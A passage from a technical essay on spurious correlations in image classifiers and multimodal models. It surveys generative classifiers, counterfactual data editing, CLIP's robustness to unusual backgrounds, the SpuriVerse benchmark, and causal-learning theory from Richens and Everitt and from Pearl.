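| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour in photographs of faces | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

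The generative classifier did better in all five changed settings without any information about groups or environments. In the familiar setting, it did worse than ordinary training on faces, and by more than ten points on comments. Its lead on faces nearly disappears when it is compared with an ordinary network trained on equal numbers of each hair colour, which reached 68.9% accuracy in the worst group.

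The Waterbirds result probably exaggerates the benefit. All the classifiers started from random weights, which explains why ordinary training did so much worse here than in the experiments with ImageNet networks. But the generative classifier worked on images already compressed by a network trained on other pictures. With a simple compression method fitted only to Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, which is still almost twice the figure for ordinary training. On the tissue images, the simple method did better, with 93.8%.

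*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* also uses artificial data to show when the approach fails. In this data, one core feature was reliable enough to determine the label, a spurious feature predicted it correctly 90% of the time, and 1,024 other features were noise. A simple generative method put almost no weight on the spurious feature after only 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. The researchers then made the core feature four times as variable, so that it alone would predict the label correctly about 95% of the time. With this change, the generative method did worse than logistic regression both on data like the training data and on shifted data.

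The approach therefore assumes that core features are more consistent than spurious ones. That may well be true of a bird's shape, but it is much less certain for dancers, whose limbs can be almost anywhere while the stage behind them stays the same.

The amount of computation diffusion classifiers need is another obstacle. Classifying one photograph into one of two classes, with 100 samples of noise, takes 200 runs of a network with 395 million parameters. Each satellite image takes about 8,200 runs because there are 62 classes, whereas an ordinary classifier needs one run per image. The paper describes the computation required by diffusion classifiers as impractically high.

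### Edited and paired photographs

Interventions could distinguish the three causal graphs, but more photographs could not. Editing one feature of a picture while keeping the rest the same, for instance by painting out the stage, approximates an intervention. Because the edit changes the picture and not the event, it can show what the written label depends on but not what made the person dance.

Edited pictures can also go into the training set. Suppose someone copies each of the 2,000 dancer and runner photographs, removes the stage where there is one, adds one where there isn't, and keeps the label. In the resulting 4,000 photographs, a stage appears behind half of the dancers and half of the runners. The stage no longer helps predict the label, so ordinary training would favour the arms. The loss function is unchanged, which supports the view that the fault lay in the collection of photographs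 and not in the loss alone.

Some image pairs keep the surroundings the same but change the activity, and therefore the label. Jacquot's photographs, for example, show the same person with the same cup, drinking in one picture and not in the other. Such pairs make the room and the cup useless as cues without anyone having to list them, but someone has to stage every picture.

Data augmentation is a cruder form of editing that is already routine. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as a way of removing features, since a network can't rely on colour if training keeps changing the colours at random. This helps if the builder chooses alterations that destroy the spurious feature, but does harm if the alterations destroy a core one.

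Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, let the network's own behaviour determine what to edit. For a picture of a goose, their program picks another bird that the network considers plausible, such as a coot, and searches for the regions whose removal would do most to change the answer from "goose" to "coot". It fills those regions with blurred or averaged colour and keeps the label "goose". The network then trains on both versions:

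$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\text{original})+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\text{edited}).$$

Covering the cue that a network already relies on raised the accuracy of CLIP, a caption-matching model, by 5.7% on ImageNet and by 18% on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, paintings and other renderings of the same kinds of object. ResNet-101, an older type of network, gained 9.5% on ImageNet-R when trained on a smaller version of ImageNet. These gains are consistent with the explanation that once a network has learned one predictive cue, too little error is left for it to learn others. Covering that cue raises the error again, so the network has to learn from the cues that remain.

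However, the program looks for regions that matter to the network, whether they are core or spurious. In Chen and colleagues' example, a network should be able to recognise a swan by its head, neck or wings, and they want it to use all three. This makes the network less dependent on any single cue, but it does not separate core cues from spurious ones. If a network already recognised dancers by their arms, the program would cover the arms and leave the stage among the cues the network could still learn from.

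## Whether large models trained on broad data still rely on correlations

CLIP, which matches images to captions, improved when it was trained on pictures with its main cues covered, even though it had already learned from a far more varied collection than ImageNet. Most of the other networks described so far learned from narrow collections with a fixed list of labels, and researchers had often planted a correlation in them. If narrow collections cause shortcuts, a model trained on a large part of the internet should recognise dancers in almost any setting.

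### Learning from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP to learn from captions instead of labels. They searched the internet for images whose accompanying text contained one of 500,000 words or phrases, and collected 400 million pairs of images and texts. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each text. The score $s_{ij}$ measures how closely image $i$ matches text $j$. Training takes $N$ pairs at a time and minimises

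$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for picking the right text for each image, and the right-hand term is the same loss for picking the right image for each text. The main change is that CLIP chooses from 32,768 texts that change at every step instead of from a fixed list.

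To classify a photograph, CLIP is given each label as a caption, such as "a photo of a dancer", and picks the caption that matches best. On ImageNet, CLIP was as accurate as the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 had trained on.

A stage is less useful when there are this many possible answers, as with the 400 Kinetics actions. Suppose 20 of the 32,768 texts describe people on stages. Narrowing the answer to those 20 texts leaves a loss of $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats, compared with 0.199 when the only answers are "dancer" and "runner". To reduce the loss further, CLIP has to use something else, such as a microphone or the position of the body. Using the stage still lowers the loss because it rules out most of the texts, so training doesn't teach CLIP to ignore it.

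### Which correlations varied data breaks

Radford and colleagues found that CLIP was much more robust to changes of setting than ImageNet networks of the same accuracy. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) examined possible reasons one at a time and concluded that the choice of training data accounts for most of the gain, while the captions, the loss function and the size of the training set matter little or not at all. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also reports that models trained the way CLIP was, but on captioned ImageNet photographs, lack this robustness, while those trained on broader collections have it.

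Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, varied the mixture of training images while keeping the total number similar. They started with captioned photographs and added sketches, paintings, clip art and other styles. They then tested the models on sketches of certain classes. Except in the bottom row of the table, the models had trained on photographs of these classes but never on sketches of them.

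| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, and sketches of other possible answers | 19.2% |
| Photographs, and sketches of things that were not possible answers | 27.1% |
| Photographs, other styles, and sketches of other possible answers | 28.1% |
| Photographs, other styles, and sketches of things that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
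| Photographs, other styles, and sketches that included the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on paintings and clip art helped the models recognise sketches, but training on sketches of other possible answers did not. Kempf and colleagues suggest that a model trained on sketches of only some classes may learn to assign every sketch to one of those classes. When the training sketches showed things that were not possible answers, this shortcut no longer led to wrong answers, and accuracy rose by eight or nine points.

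The same thing could happen with dancers. If all the street photographs added to the collection show runners, a street becomes a better sign of a runner than before.

Kempf and colleagues also found that ordinary classifiers became more robust when trained on more styles, which supports the view that the data matter most. But the CLIP models still did better than the classifiers, so captions may help more than the 2022 paper concluded.

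Varied data doesn't remove a correlation that all the sources share. As Bottou suggested, most people who publish a picture of someone near a phone probably choose one taken during a call, and they are likely to do so on any website and in any country. A billion photographs chosen this way contain the correlation between phones and calls, just as a thousand do.

### Animals in unusual places

Many animals appear mostly against one kind of background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds. CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of water birds shown on water but only 70.1% of those shown on land. For land birds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

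*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a test that uses real photographs from the nature website iNaturalist. It covers 45 kinds of animal, each shown against a usual and a less usual background. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees. The table shows average results for several other models.

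| Model | Training data | Usual background | Unusual background |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base size | 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 52.2% |
| CLIP, base size | 2 billion pairs | 73.2% | 53.2% |
| CLIP, base size | 2 billion pairs, filtered for quality | 85.0% | 70.6% |
| CLIP, largest size | 2 billion pairs | 87.6% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary classifier, base size | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% |

Training on five times as much data hardly changed the gap between the two backgrounds, but filtering the data or using a larger network reduced it considerably. The ImageNet classifier had a smaller gap than any CLIP model of the same size.

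That comparison is unfair to CLIP. Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to build the test, keeping only animals for which its accuracy changed by more than five points between backgrounds. They chose CLIP because earlier tests had targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. CounterAnimal therefore shows that different CLIP models rely on some of the same spurious cues, but not that they rely on such cues more than other networks do. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to a different set of cues, and that larger versions of CLIP did better than smaller ones.

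It's also unclear how much of the gap comes from the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) grouped similar parts of each picture, hid one group at a time from CLIP, and measured how much this weakened the match between the picture and CLIP's answer. By this method, the background accounted for only 6.2% of the errors on CounterAnimal's usual backgrounds and 7.3% on its unusual ones. In most of the errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

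When Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes against 20 backgrounds, CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others.

These results may be compatible. If a spotted coat matches "jaguar" and "cheetah" about equally well, grassland could make CLIP answer "cheetah" even though the coat contributes far more to the match. The method would then attribute the error to the animal, although CLIP might have classified the same jaguar correctly in a forest. The edited pictures may also have looked unfamiliar in other ways, which would exaggerate the effect of the background.

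Wang and colleagues tested whether captions that mention the background help a model separate it from the object. They fine-tuned CLIP, which means they trained it further on a smaller and more specific collection. The pictures showed nine kinds of object, each with its own background colour 80% of the time. Neither captions that named only the object nor those that also named the colour made CLIP noticeably more robust than ordinary training with labels did.

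### Models that answer questions about pictures

Many multimodal language models use CLIP or a similar network to process images. According to *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025), CLIP and the multimodal models built on it are more accurate on combinations of concepts that often appeared together in CLIP's training data.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects mistakes that such models make because of spurious cues. For example, a model may answer that the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella in bright sunshine. The researchers took 11,225 questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o labelled 1,717 of these errors as caused by spurious cues, and people agreed with 194 of those labels. For each of the 194 cases, the researchers generated ten pictures with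 the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

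GPT-4o scored low on the original pictures because the researchers chose ones it had got wrong. But the other models also did worse than chance, which suggests that the same cues misled them.

The test shows that these errors happen but doesn't measure how common they are. The 194 cases that people accepted make up less than 2% of GPT-4o's mistakes, but GPT-4o did the first round of sorting and may have missed many others.

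Warning GPT-4o about spurious features, and asking it to describe them before answering, raised its score on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning worked better, raising the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model, from 35.2% to 78.4% on cues that were not in its fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues think the model learned a general strategy of using the whole scene. But its overall performance on other questions fell by 14%, so it may partly have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which is always wrong in this test.

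A spurious cue can also produce a right answer. *MVI-Bench* (2025) describes a picture of two overlapping books and a receipt. A model correctly answered that there were two books, but it had counted the two books as one book and the receipt as the second. When the researchers covered the receipt, the answer changed.

The newest models Yang and colleagues tested date from early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how well Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would do. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to remove learned associations between objects and backgrounds, on the grounds that multimodal models may still rely on them when the object is missing or hard to see.

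### The causal-confusion argument

Some researchers expect reliance on correlations to limit what developers can achieve by training larger models on more data. They call a model causally confused if it is wrong about what causes what. For example, because dancers often appear on stages, a causally confused model might try to turn passers-by into dancers by building a stage.

1. Developers train large models mainly to predict a fixed body of data, by minimising the average error.
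2. The data leave out some relevant circumstances, so no model can predict perfectly, and a correlation that comes from a hidden common cause can lower the loss.
3. Training therefore produces models that use such correlations.
4. More data of the same kind will not help, because the strength of a correlation depends on how common each hidden circumstance is, and this may be different where people use the model.
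5. People use these models to act, and actions can create situations unlike anything in the training data. The correlations then fail, and the model makes bad decisions.

For example, suppose that a person on a stage is a dancer 95% of the time in some towns, but only 10% of the time in others, where runners collect medals on stage. If half of the stage photographs come from each kind of town, and nothing in a photograph shows which kind it is, the best estimate of the probability that the person is a dancer is 52.5%. That is far from the true rate in both kinds of town, and adding a million more photographs in the same proportions would not change it.

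*Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* is otherwise optimistic about larger models, but it makes a similar point about action. A model trained on a fixed dataset learns $P(X \mid Y)$, how often $X$ occurs when $Y$ does. To act well, it needs $P(X \mid \text{do}(A))$, the probability of $X$ if it takes action $A$.

The assumption that the circumstances stay hidden may be wrong. A large model may infer the kind of town from shop signs, buildings or a caption, and use a different probability for each kind. This inference can't be confirmed without labels or an experiment, but a good guess is often enough for prediction.

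Another reply is that broad data contain records of interventions. The internet includes drug trials, repair manuals and physics textbooks, and predicting such text well requires some knowledge of causes. People also learn most of their science by reading rather than by doing experiments. A model could learn from such text that rulers don't cause skin cancer.

However, the same model might still rate a mole as more dangerous when there is a ruler beside it, because it learned to process images from pictures, not from the textbook. Learning about causes also doesn't remove the reason to use a correlation. In the example with the arms and the stage, the network with the lowest loss used both cues, and using both would still give the lowest loss if the network had also learned which of them was an effect of dancing.

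A model may also learn how to discover causes without doing any experiments during training. For example, it could read many accounts of people trying the switches on a panel one at a time to find out what each does, and later do the same with a new panel. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that models can learn such strategies from passive data in several settings, especially when the data include explanations. The paper says that whether this would work in practice without its simplifying assumptions is an open question, and that models that learn by acting would probably develop more robust strategies.

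The argument depends most on whether further training can correct what a model learned from the fixed data. The success of last-layer retraining suggests that it often can, because the model has already learned the useful features. The Qwen result also suggests this, although the model did worse on ordinary questions. But *Interpreting CLIP* found that fine-tuning CLIP models on ImageNet made them less robust to new kinds of picture, though they were still more robust than ordinary ImageNet networks.

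The argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that more data will remove causal confusion, but it doesn't show that causal confusion will stop larger models from improving. With CLIP, larger networks and better data reduced the gap between backgrounds but didn't close it.

### What an agent must learn to adapt to every change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) assumes that an agent already copes well with changes, and proves what it must have learned. An agent here is anything that makes a decision to achieve a goal, which includes a classifier whose goal is to give the right label.

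The changes they consider are local interventions. A local intervention alters a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, for example by setting it to one value or by swapping "yes" and "no". Random mixtures of such interventions also count. The agent's regret after a change is the difference between the best average result possible and the agent's own. The theorem applies if the regret is at most $\delta$ after every such change $\sigma$:

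$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta,$$

where $U$ measures success, $\pi_\sigma$ is the agent's way of making decisions and $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best way.

If $\delta$ is zero, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that affects success. If $\delta$ is small, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to $\delta$, and it may miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

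The proof uses the points at which the best decision changes. Suppose a classifier sees only whether a person's arms are up, and someone decides at random who dances and who runs, so that a share $r$ of the people are dancers. Among people with raised arms, the best answer changes from "runner" to "dancer" when

$$0.9\,r = 0.1\,(1-r),$$

which gives $r = 0.1$. Among people with lowered arms, it changes at $r = 0.9$. Anyone who knew only these two values could calculate that dancers raise their arms 90% of the time and runners 10%. If dancing had no effect on the arms, the answer would change at $r = 0.5$ in both cases. The classifier's answers therefore reveal that dancing affects the arms, and how strongly.

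The theorem assumes that the agent adapts to local interventions on all the variables in its environment, not just to new backgrounds. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the circumstances and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine success. Classification meets this last condition, but most tasks in which an agent acts on the world don't. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that does this. The theorem holds only for "almost all" environments, because in a few finely balanced cases a variable can change without affecting the best decision.

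None of this shows that a particular classifier has learned a causal model. A high score on ImageNet, or even in several new settings, is a much weaker result than low regret after every local intervention, and the network trained on the original dancer photographs fails at the festival. An ordinary classifier gives the same answer to the same picture however common dancers are, so its answer can't change at $r = 0.1$ or any other value. But with a multimodal model, someone can state in the prompt what share of the people are dancers and see where the answer changes.

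The theorem is more useful for showing what training can't guarantee. A learning method can guarantee good decisions after all these changes only if its training data and assumptions together determine the causal graph. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classification task in which the label causes the features. One labelled dataset usually fits several causal graphs, so no amount of such data can provide the guarantee by itself.

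### Pearl's limit on learning from observation

This is a case of a more general limit described by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal graphs. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, summarises Pearl's position as a ladder with three levels. For the dancers, the questions at each level might be:

- **Association,** $P(Y \mid X=x)$: how many of the people with raised arms are dancers?
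- **Intervention,** $P(Y \mid \text{do}(X=x))$: how many people would be dancers if someone made everyone raise their arms?
- **Counterfactuals,** $P(Y_x \mid X=x', Y=y')$: would the annotator have called this dancer a runner if she had kept her arms down?

Observational data are enough for questions about association. Answering the other questions generally requires assumptions about what causes what, even with more data or a larger network.

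Fokoué concludes that any system that learns only from observational data, including nearly all current language and image models, is "provably restricted" to association. The mathematics doesn't support a claim that strong. A language model's training text can include a report that researchers told 50 runners to raise their arms and that none of them became dancers. The report is observational data for the model, but it records the result of an intervention, so the model can use it to answer a question about the effect of intervening.

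Fokoué accepts that regularities in the training data can make a model appear to reason about causes, but doesn't count this as genuine causal understanding. Pearl's result doesn't settle that dispute, because it concerns which questions can be answered from a given set of data and allows for answers that use additional causal knowledge. Text supplies a lot of such knowledge, though some of it is false and much of it won't apply to the case at hand.

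Unlike still images, video shows the order of events, and it often shows people changing things. But it doesn't always show why a change happened. A runner may raise her arms because she has just won or because a photographer asked her to, and only the photographer's request is an intervention from outside the race. A model that treats both cases as the same event could still mistake raised arms, an effect of winning, for a cause of it.

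A model that trains on the results of its own actions gets more direct evidence about causes, because it can act and observe what follows. If it sometimes chooses the action at random, no hidden common cause can explain the difference in outcomes. But this evidence covers only what the model can change. A model that answers questions about photographs can learn how people respond to its answers. To learn from its own actions whether a stage makes people dance, it would have to put up stages in some places and not others.
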